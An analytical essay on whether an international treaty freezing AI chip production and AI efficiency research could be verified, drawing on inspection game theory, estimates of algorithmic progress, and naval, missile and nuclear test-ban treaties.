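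The gain from cheating, G, also depends on what the violator believes. A government that agreed with MIRI's researchers about superintelligence would consider G negative for a project that led that far, and would avoid it even without a penalty. Governments are more likely to be tempted if they think the danger is exaggerated, or if they expect to stop at a useful capability short of the dangerous one. Persuading them otherwise would lower G without any inspections.

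### States, firms and individuals

A penalty of 9.5 times the gain is hard to impose on a great power. No court can fine the United States or China, and under the MIRI draft, either could probably veto a collective penalty against itself. The other penalties are sanctions, the threat of force and the collapse of the agreement, all of which also hurt the state that imposes them. If the other side can respond only by ending its own compliance, P is no larger than the value of the deal to the violator. The research freeze in the table would then deter a state only if the deal were worth 9.5 times as much to it as successful cheating. A state also controls the police and courts that would investigate a violation on its territory, so r is likely to be lowest for the states that are hardest to penalize.

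A government can punish a firm much more harshly, by taking away its chips, revoking its licence to operate and imprisoning its managers. But a company can't lose more money than it is worth. If a secret method would double a company's value, confiscating the whole company is a penalty equal to G, so inspectors would need a better than even chance of catching it to deter it. At the discovery rate for small-scale research, confiscation alone would deter only companies that expected to gain less than about a tenth of their value. Prison sentences could make up the difference, because managers would serve them while shareholders collected most of the gain. Firms also employ many potential informants, which raises r.

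For an individual, the penalty is large and the gain usually small. A researcher who makes a forbidden discovery at home can't publish it under their own name, sell it openly or put it on a CV. Detection may be very unlikely. If the chance of being caught were 0.01 a year (an invented figure) over two years, the penalty would have to be about fifty times the gain to deter them, but several years in prison may well outweigh the satisfaction of a private experiment by that much. This reasoning fails for people who break the ban on principle. It also fails for people whose own government has ordered the work, because that government won't prosecute them and may imprison them for refusing.

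The same research freeze could therefore hold against almost all individuals and most firms and still fail against the few governments that matter most.

### Why some cheating and some inspection would persist

So far the discovery rate has been a fixed number. In practice, inspectors decide where to look, and violators try to guess where. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this contest.

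Avenhaus's clearest example is ticket inspection on public transport in Munich. Passengers either pay the fare or risk a fine if an inspector checks them, and the transport company pays for every check. If all passengers bought tickets, the company would save money by stopping inspections. Passengers would then stop paying and inspections would become worthwhile again, so neither universal payment nor an absence of inspections can last.

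The contest has a single equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The company checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, the company checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% travel without paying.

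The fare has no effect on how many people cheat. A higher fare makes cheating more tempting, but the company responds with more checks until the temptation is gone. The amount of cheating depends on how expensive the checks are. If the same held for the two freezes, violations would be more common where inspection costs more. A code audit costs more than a satellite pass and exposes more secrets, so inspectors would tolerate more doubt about a laboratory than about a fab.

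The comparison is limited because a transport company keeps the fines and so makes a small profit from each cheat it catches, while treaty inspectors gain by preventing harm and would keep inspecting at a loss if they thought the harm great enough. A city can also tolerate 2.5% of passengers riding free, but a single successful violation could defeat the purpose of an AI freeze. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. Inspectors who visit the same few laboratories would have the same problem.

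A treaty body can also make only a limited number of visits. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how to spread them over a fixed period, using military production limits and seismic events under a nuclear test ban as examples. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, explains and extends Dresher's game, in which the inspected state can count the visits and so knows how many are left.

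The smallest case has two years and one inspection. The state gains 1 if it cheats successfully and loses 1 if it is caught. If the inspector always came in the same year, the state would cheat in the other. The inspector therefore does best to choose at random, coming in the first year with probability one-third and otherwise in the second. The state's best strategy is to cheat in the first year with probability one-third. Otherwise it waits, and cheats in the second year if the inspector has already come. It gains one-third on average, and no schedule with a single inspection can lower that.

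Michael Maschler found in 1966 that an inspector does better by announcing the random schedule in advance and committing to it. The state then knows its exact odds and has no reason to gamble as long as inspections remain. In the two-year example, the chance of any violation falls from five in nine to three in nine. The remaining violations all occur in the second year, after the inspector has used the only visit. This suggests that negotiators should design inspections so that the inspected state can never tell when they have run out.

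The inspectorate's commitment has to be believable. It could let the other side watch the random draw, but it would also need a budget that nobody could cut, because governments would be tempted to cut it after years without a violation.

One of Von Stengel's results is encouraging for a research freeze. In his game, the state can cheat several times for different rewards, as it might by gradually stealing enough nuclear material for a bomb. If the penalty for each attempt is proportional to what the attempt would have gained, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded. Inspectors can therefore plan their visits well without knowing how far a secret programme has got. But the game assumes that an inspection at the right time always finds the violation, which would not hold for an undeclared laboratory because inspectors would not know which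 building to visit.

### False alarms

Inspectors can also accuse an innocent party, because permitted plants and experiments can resemble forbidden ones. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which any test can miss a real effect or report one that isn't there. A more sensitive test usually misses fewer real effects but raises more false alarms.

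False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. Let A be the chance that inspectors wrongly accuse a party that complies, and suppose that it suffers the full penalty P when they do. Only the difference between D and A now deters, and with K at zero the penalty must be at least

P = (1 − D)G / (D − A)

For research on a few chips, D was 9.5%. If A is 5% over the same two years, the necessary penalty rises from 9.5 to 20 times G. If A reaches 9.5%, no penalty is large enough, because honest and dishonest parties run the same risk of a penalty. In a fab freeze, where D is 99.3%, a 5% chance of a false alarm has almost no effect on the necessary penalty. Inspectors would normally investigate before anyone imposed a penalty, so an innocent party would seldom suffer all of P, but even an investigation takes time, exposes secrets and damages the party's reputation.

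The number of places to watch makes the difference larger. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 laboratories, ten of which are cheating, and their methods catch 70% of cheats and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They will flag seven guilty laboratories and about fifty innocent ones, so seven out of eight accusations will be wrong, and governments may learn to ignore them. Fewer than twenty fabs matter for AI chips, so the same 5% error rate would produce about one false accusation at most, and a visit could settle it.

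False alarms also explain why a treaty may never reach perfect compliance. In Avenhaus's arms control model without false alarms, a state complies whenever detection is good enough. Once he adds them, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium. If the state always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to stop inspecting, and the state would then cheat. In equilibrium, the state violates the treaty with a probability that rises with the false alarm rate and falls as detection improves.

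For example, suppose that the inspector gains ten times as much from catching a violation as it loses from a false alarm, that the false alarm rate is 10%, and that penalties are high enough to keep the state from always cheating. The state would cheat about 1.4% of the time if the chance of detection were 70%, and 9.5% of the time if the chance were 9.5%.

Avenhaus's solution is again commitment. The inspector always inspects and credibly announces how sensitive the test will be. The best choice is the lowest false alarm rate at which the state has no reason to cheat, and the state then complies. In a research freeze, the parties would have to accept in advance that inspectors will sometimes accuse innocent laboratories, because a test that never did so would catch nobody. They would also have to agree in advance on how to clear those laboratories.

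### Cheating out of fear

A state may also cheat when it does not want to get ahead. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates this with Rousseau's Stag Hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes stag best, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave is better off chasing a rabbit first.

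Suppose, using invented payoffs, that each of two states values mutual compliance at 4, cheating while the other complies at 3, mutual cheating at 2, and complying while the other cheats at 0. Neither state gains by cheating if the other complies. But if a state thinks the chance that the other is cheating is more than one-third, it does better on average by cheating.

Inspections can reduce this suspicion much only if they would probably have found a secret project. Suppose a state begins with a 40% suspicion that its rival has one, and inspectors then search for the full T years and find nothing. At the detection rates in the table, its suspicion should fall to 0.4% for a secret fab, 17% for research that needs large experiments, and 38% for small-scale research. The last figure is still above the one-third at which the state would start its own programme. Two honest states could therefore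 keep the fab freeze but break the research freeze because each fears that the other is cheating.

Officials may not even consider that both sides could hold back. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one and if both did, and it recommended building. It never mentioned the option that neither would build. A planner who assumes that a rival has a secret laboratory would make the same mistake.

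Jervis argues that this fear depends most on how much a state would lose by being cheated. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. If complying while the other cheats is worth 1 instead of 0 in the invented payoffs, the tolerable level of suspicion rises from one-third to one-half. A fab freeze gives states this margin, because a state that learns of a rival's half-built fab has years to respond. With research, the margin depends on how far ahead one secret discovery could put a rival. American officials disagreed about this question in the debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive a Soviet lead in that one weapon, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

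He also recommends dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's behaviour at every step and loses little if the other cheats. Chip limits suit this approach because two governments could each move a few thousand chips into monitored buildings, count each other's, and then move more. Research is harder to divide, since one discovery can be worth several years of ordinary progress and the other side can't count the ideas a laboratory has given up.

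Inspection can't remove the fear entirely. Jervis points out that even a perfect system can't guarantee that a peaceful state won't become aggressive later. Under a research freeze, that state might by then have accumulated unused ideas.

### Suspicion and preventive force

A state that fears a hidden programme could attack instead of starting one of its own. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study when a military investment by one state leads another to strike before the investment pays off. If the investment is perfectly transparent, peace prevails because the first state knows that starting would provoke an attack. If the investment can stay hidden, the first state may try to finish it before its rival can act. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists.

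The two freezes resemble these two situations. A threat to destroy any new leading-edge fab could deter construction without anyone carrying it out, because the builder could not expect to finish unseen. Nobody could threaten a secret laboratory with equal confidence, because there may be no identifiable building to destroy.

Suppose a state would lose L if a rival's secret project succeeded, and would lose W by launching an attack that was certain to stop it. Attacking is worthwhile on average if L multiplied by the probability that the project exists is greater than W. After a fruitless search for small-scale research, that probability was still 38%, so L has to be only 2.7 times W. After a fruitless search for a fab, it was 0.4%, so L has to be more than 200 times W. A government that considered a rival's superintelligence a threat to its survival might think L was 2.7 times W, but probably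 not more than 200 times.

An attack on research would be much less certain to succeed than this calculation assumes, which reduces the temptation to attack. An attacker that couldn't locate the laboratory would have to hit what it could find, such as declared data centres, power supplies or fabs. Destroying the chips needed to run a secret method might limit the method's value, but the attack would punish a state for owning visible hardware whether or not it had cheated.

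The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that suspicion can lead to war when inspections don't settle the matter. The formula assumes that compliance is worth zero, but this no longer holds for a state in that position. If it expects an attack whether or not it has a secret programme, it loses little by starting one, and it may hope that the programme will deter the attack.

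## What a secret efficiency gain is worth when chips are frozen

When anyone can buy AI chips, a better training method is worth about as much as the chips it replaces. Tripling the efficiency of a 1,000-chip cluster has the same effect as adding 2,000 chips, which would have cost about $60 million at 2025 prices. Under a fab freeze with working chip tracking, a violator couldn't secretly add 2,000 chips at any price. The method would then be worth whatever those extra chips would let the violator do, and inspectors couldn't count it the way they count chips. Its value depends mainly on whether, and how soon, better methods could let a small hidden cluster train a dangerous model.

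### How long a hidden cluster stays too small

Suppose a dangerous model would take R FLOP to train with the best methods known today, and a hidden cluster can deliver H FLOP in the longest run its owner will wait for. If better methods divide the requirement by a factor g every year, it falls to R/gᵗ after t years. The cluster is big enough once this equals H, which takes

t = ln(R/H) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

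Nobody knows R, but suppose it is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the optimistic assumptions behind the MIRI draft's limits, the sixteen H100s that anyone may own without monitoring could provide about a thousandth of that in a year. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, whose cooling equipment resembles a hospital's, could provide about a sixteenth.

| Yearly improvement g | 16 chips (R/H = 1,000) | 1,000 chips (R/H = 16) |
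|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17 years | 6.8 years |
| 3 | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 3.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 | 2.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 60 | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |

An error in R affects the wait much less than an error in g does. If the dangerous model needed ten times as much compute, the wait would lengthen by about two years at g = 3 and by about seven months at g = 60.

Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the amount of monitored compute has to grow over time or start large. To keep the same safety margin, governments would have to halve the size limit for unmonitored clusters every seven or eight months at g = 3, and every two months at g = 60. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects control through compute to become infeasible eventually if progress continues. Some of the margin would be gone before a treaty began. Scher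 and colleagues expect models trained at their 10²⁴ FLOP limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

The waiting time t also affects deterrence, because a secret project that has to make all the progress itself may be discovered during that time. At the invented discovery rate of 0.05 a year, the penalty needed to deter the owner of sixteen chips is 0.75 times the gain at g = 1.5, 2.7 times the gain at g = 3 and 11 times the gain at g = 60.

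### How fast methods have improved

Published estimates of g range from less than 2 to about 60. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

The usual figure for language models, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training text. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and text, and that this effect grows exponentially over time. They then estimated the growth rate using models from 2012 to 2023.

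That figure covers only pre-training, and with later data its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the paper's authors, discusses another weakness. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, and correcting this might reduce the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained models of different sizes in the same way, so the differences between them showed how much capability extra compute adds. They attributed the remaining improvement in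 frontier models to better methods and data.

Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but it depends heavily on which Llama generation they use. The central values run from 4 to 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each of a series of capability levels, it fits a line through the models that set new records between 2023 and 2025 for reaching that level with the least compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. The post's overall forecast for the following year is a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

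Readers of the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that this method is unreliable because the individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. One pointed out that developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and that training compute doesn't include the extra computation reasoning models use when they answer. The same reader suspected that two wasteful early models had inflated the result. Removing them lowered the average from about 60-fold a year to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The post also compares two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months later and outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year.

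Most estimates from 2026 are lower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models and found that progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given test score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that training to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 became 700 times more efficient from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

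The newest figure, from October, is also about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. It comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which pools four estimates. The main one measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. The Epoch AI article gives a preferred estimate of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, to allow for improvements after pre-training that most studies miss.

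| Source | What it measures | Yearly factor | Wait if R/H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 13 years |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, mainly the cost of running models | 2.5 | 7.5 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 6.3 years |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | 3.5 | 5.5 years |
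| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6 | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including later stages of training | 10 | 3 years |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 1.7–2.5 years |

### Which rate a secret project would face

MIRI's figures are so high partly because they measure catch-up, meaning how quickly developers learn to reproduce existing capabilities with less compute. A developer that is catching up can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

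If nobody has built a dangerous model yet, a secret project has no such teacher. It could use distillation to match the best models that existed when the freeze began, but going further would require progress at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The compute behind the top-scoring model in their data rose nearly 5,000-fold in about two years, far more than any gain from better methods. For a first dangerous model, the estimates between 2.5 and 10 are therefore a better guide than those between 16 and 60. The higher estimates would apply if a dangerous model's weights or outputs leaked, because others could then copy its abilities with far fewer chips.

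A secret project would also lose most of the help that developers now give one another. Much of the measured progress comes from published methods or methods that employees took to a new job. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that if leading companies kept their innovations to themselves, progress could slow substantially for developers with little compute. A research freeze that stopped publication would have the same effect on a violator.

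However, a violator could gain a lot without discovering anything new. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers get up to 61 times as much from their compute as small developers do. Even within one company, the more efficient models get about 40 times as much from their compute as the less efficient ones. Some of these differences probably come from tuning models to do well on the tests, but part must be skill. A government that recruited people from the best company could start with that company's methods. This gain would happen only once, but it could be worth several years of ordinary progress.

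Better training data may also explain much of the improvement. Epoch AI argues that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and artificial text, and pay large sums for this data. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. A secret project could keep using any data it already had, but would struggle to place large orders without attracting attention.

### Whether progress would continue with fewer people and chips

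All of these rates come from a period when everything that supports research was growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year and that efficiency improved two- to sixfold a year. Tadepalli reports that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. A freeze would stop the growth in chips, and a ban on efficiency research would reduce the number of people working on it.

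Nobody has measured how much g would fall. As an illustration, suppose ln(g) is proportional to the square root of research effort, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Cutting effort to 10% of its present level, the top of Scher's speculative range for a criminal ban, would then reduce g from 3 to about 1.4, and the owner of sixteen chips would wait 20 years instead of 6.3. If g had been 16, it would fall to 2.4, and the wait would lengthen from 2.5 years to about 8.

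Even this may be too favourable to the violator, because it assumes that progress continues at a constant rate. In most industries, ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues explain that with a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls over time unless each advance makes the next one sufficiently easier. Past estimates suggest that advances in AI haven't done this without help from AI systems themselves.

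Tadepalli's figures allow a rough calculation if we assume that progress follows the same square-root rule and that doubling the staff each year only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If every researcher kept working after the freeze but nobody joined them, efficiency would improve about 35-fold in ten years, compared with 10,000-fold at the old rate. With a tenth of the researchers, it would improve about sixfold. The calculation attributes past progress entirely to growth in staff and ignores work by AI agents, so the exact numbers mean little. But it suggests that extending past rates for a decade could greatly exaggerate a secret project's progress.

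### Whether researchers can replace chips

A violator with few chips might try to compensate with more or better researchers, who could run fewer, more carefully designed experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, mostly for the years each company was active between 2014 and 2024.

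They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a firm increases its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, firms can readily replace researchers with compute, or compute with researchers. If σ is 0, firms need the two in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

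Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from the same data depending on how they measured compute. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured compute in ordinary operations, but at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they measured it in experiments close to the size of the firm's largest models.

The answers differ because, relative to wages, the price of an operation fell sharply while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As operations became cheaper, firms used far more of them per employee, as one would expect if compute can replace people. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so fast. Firms still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without these experiments.

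The difference would be very large for a violator. Suppose a project loses nine-tenths of its chips but keeps all its researchers, and give the two inputs equal weight, which is an invented figure. If σ is 2.58, the project's effective research effort falls to about 46% of its earlier level, and expanding its research staff to two and a half times its original size would restore it. If σ is 0, effort falls to 10%, and hiring more researchers does not raise it.

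Neither estimate is solid. The data consist of 27 observations, each of one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that everything other than the final runs cost about nine times as much as those runs. A wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line. But the estimate based on near-frontier experiments stayed near or below zero in all their checks.

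The near-frontier result is also less discouraging for a small secret project than for a company like OpenAI. A project that plans to train a model on 1,000 hidden chips needs to run experiments near that scale, not near the scale of the world's largest models. It would probably still miss methods that look useful only at larger scales, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most past progress to changes whose benefit grows with scale.

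AI systems might also replace the missing researchers. Tadepalli, and separately Cunningham and colleagues, examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff, as under both freezes. In Tadepalli's simulations it does in 49% of cases, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating, each one-point rise on a capability index would have to make AI research 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% and think it has been increasing.

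*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether a shortage of compute would prevent such an acceleration. All three works are mainly about developers with very large numbers of chips. A violator with a small hidden cluster would have to divide it between running AI researchers and testing their ideas, so acceleration is less likely. It is a more serious possibility for a state that hides tens of thousands of chips or can use monitored chips for research without inspectors noticing.

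### Scarce chips and the case of DeepSeek

A shortage of chips slows efficiency research, but it also gives developers a stronger reason to do it. A developer that can buy more chips may not bother looking for a method that saves a third of its compute. If it can't buy more, such a method is one of the few ways left to improve its models. Chip limits would therefore encourage the research that undermines them. This would also apply to legal developers if the research freeze were weak, since they could spend the money they had set aside for chips on researchers and data.

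A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* doubts that the stronger incentive would produce much. The commenter argues that most clever innovations would never have happened if the price of computation had stayed constant, because researchers found them by trial and error and could not have afforded the trials. The commenter expects scarcity to push researchers towards small adjustments with no lasting value. Another participant in the discussion thinks hardware restrictions will eventually not be enough.

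People who argue that scarcity produces efficiency usually cite DeepSeek, which trained DeepSeek-V3 under American export controls with far fewer chip-hours than Meta used for the comparable Llama 3.1 405B. Within months of OpenAI releasing its reasoning model o1, DeepSeek also seemed to have matched it using less training compute. They argue that the controls forced DeepSeek to find savings that its richer rivals had overlooked.

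The comparison with Llama probably overstates DeepSeek's efficiency gain. One critic of MIRI's estimate said the developer of Llama 3.1 405B was widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Epoch AI finds DeepSeek's progress towards o1 unsurprising if methods improve several-fold a year anyway, especially if DeepSeek trained its model on other models' outputs. In that case, much of the saving came from catching up, and a chip shortage is not needed to explain it.

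In a more direct comparison, using data up to March 2025, Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did. Microsoft, which faced no export controls, used it about 60 times as efficiently. If scarcity were the main cause of efficiency, one would expect DeepSeek to be near the top. But Microsoft's figure may be high in large part because of its small Phi models, which it trained on artificial text. DeepSeek may also have become more efficient after the study period, since DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was among the models that set MIRI's record in September 2025 for the least training compute at a given level of capability.

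DeepSeek's case is fair evidence that a skilled team with fewer and weaker chips can stay close to the leaders, but poor evidence that the shortage made the team more inventive. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. Its rivals also had good reasons to save compute, because they were spending billions of dollars on it.

DeepSeek was also in an easier position than a violator would be. It had enough chips for large experiments, and it could read its competitors' papers and hire openly. A secret project under both freezes would have a stronger reason to save compute, but it would have fewer chips for experiments and far less new outside research to learn from.

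## What past treaties show about limiting only what can be counted

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the nuclear test ban of 1963 and the American–Soviet missile freeze of 1972 limited only what governments could count. The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. These four agreements are the best historical evidence on what might happen if governments could enforce limits on chips but not on research.

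### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington treaty limited capital ships, which it defined as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. It limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a capital ship for ten years. Aircraft carriers had separate tonnage limits.

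The treaty had no inspection clause. Each government told the others when it began and finished a replacement ship and how large the ship was. This was enough for battleships, because a navy could hardly hide one. The replacement rules allowed about three years for construction, roughly as long as TSMC took to build its first Arizona fab.

The treaty let each navy build as many ships of up to 10,000 tons as it liked. The United States had tried and failed to extend the agreed ratio to these smaller ships, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. The five navies went on to build more than fifty cruisers with 8-inch guns, many of them right at the 10,000-ton limit. Britain wanted seventy cruisers to police its empire but couldn't afford that many at the size the treaty had made standard, so it tried to lower the limit at conferences in 1927 and 1930.

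The London treaty of 1930 set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also capped the size of individual submarines, in most cases at 2,000 tons (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Designers then competed within the new categories. Japan armed its Mogami-class cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns, which put them in the "light" category, and replaced these with 8-inch guns after the treaties lapsed.

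Some governments also cheated on weight. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers displaced 11,000 tons or more. A foreign officer could count the cruisers in a harbour but couldn't weigh them, so even a limit on a physical quantity like tonnage was only partly verifiable.

The limits on battleships held for a little over thirteen years, until the treaty ended on 31 December 1936, two years after Japan gave notice. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because the Americans would have to shrink theirs too. By 1934 Japan's leaders no longer thought the bargain worthwhile, and secret battleships played no part in the treaty's end.

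### Missile launchers and warheads

Fifty years after the naval treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their missile launchers in the Interim Agreement, part of SALT I. A launcher was a silo or a submarine tube, and satellites could count both. The official summary in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) lists 1,054 American launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and an estimated 1,618 Soviet ones at the start of the freeze, including those under construction. Neither side could begin new silos, but each could add submarine tubes if it dismantled older launchers, up to 710 tubes for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

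There were no inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites and other "national technical means", and both promised not to interfere with the other's or to deliberately hide anything. The Americans also wanted to ban missiles on mobile launchers, because limits on them would be hard to verify. The Soviets refused, and the Americans dropped the demand and instead declared that they would regard such missiles as inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

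The negotiators agreed on definitions for some vague terms but not others. They agreed that neither side could "significantly" enlarge its silos, and that this meant by no more than 10–15%. They could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the United States announced its own definition. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was well above the American limit, and the two sides argued over whether this broke a rule the Soviets had never accepted. The MIRI draft's ban on research that would "significantly" raise capability could lead to the same argument, and a percentage would be harder to agree on for an algorithm than for a silo.

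The agreement allowed both sides to modernise their missiles and put no limit on warheads. A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, lets one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. The United States had tested MIRVs before the talks began and was already installing them. Rough counts show what they did to a fixed number of launchers:

| Force | Launchers | Warheads at one per launcher | Warheads with MIRVs |
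|---|---|---|---|
| US land-based missiles, mid-1970s | 1,054 | 1,054 | About 2,150 |
| US submarine missiles, late 1970s | 656 | 656 | About 5,100 |
| Soviet land-based missiles, mid-1980s | About 1,400 | About 1,400 | About 6,400 |

The American figures assume three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles. Published totals differ, partly because a Poseidon could carry as many as fourteen. By these counts, both sides more than quadrupled the warheads on the missiles in the table without adding a launcher. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008), describes the Soviet increase as the centre of Moscow's modernisation effort. The United States responded with a large military build-up.

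The negotiators left out warheads, which nobody could count from space, but Michael Krepon argues on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016) that verification was "hardly decisive" and that the Americans mainly wanted to keep their freedom of action. A MIRV has to be tested in flight, where the other side can watch. A committee advising the Nixon administration suggested banning such tests and thought the United States could monitor the ban adequately, according to a declassified document held by the National Security Archive. The committee added that Washington had never proposed such a ban without also demanding on-site inspection.

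The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, believed the Americans had deliberately tied a MIRV ban to inspections they knew Moscow would refuse (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2009). According to American briefing notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the agreement interrupted the momentum of Soviet programmes but did not affect American ones, such as MIRVs.

The agreement was to last five years. When it expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a successor. In 1974 they had agreed in outline to allow each side 1,320 launchers with MIRVs (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*), but the technology was already well established by then.

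### Nuclear tests above and below ground

Verification was a more genuine obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1958 American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva to work out what such a ban would require. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). But an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so somebody would have to visit the site in doubtful cases.

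The two sides then spent years arguing about the number of visits. American officials discussed 100 a year in 1959. In the early 1960s their standard figure was 20, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors in Soviet territory. By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven, though President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, and Nikita Khrushchev was offering three. Both sides' numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and War on the Rocks points out that neither came from a technical expert.

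Part of the dispute arose because an American Air Force unit greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. After a series of American underground tests in 1958, the unit reported that telling tests from earthquakes would be much harder than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet side rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

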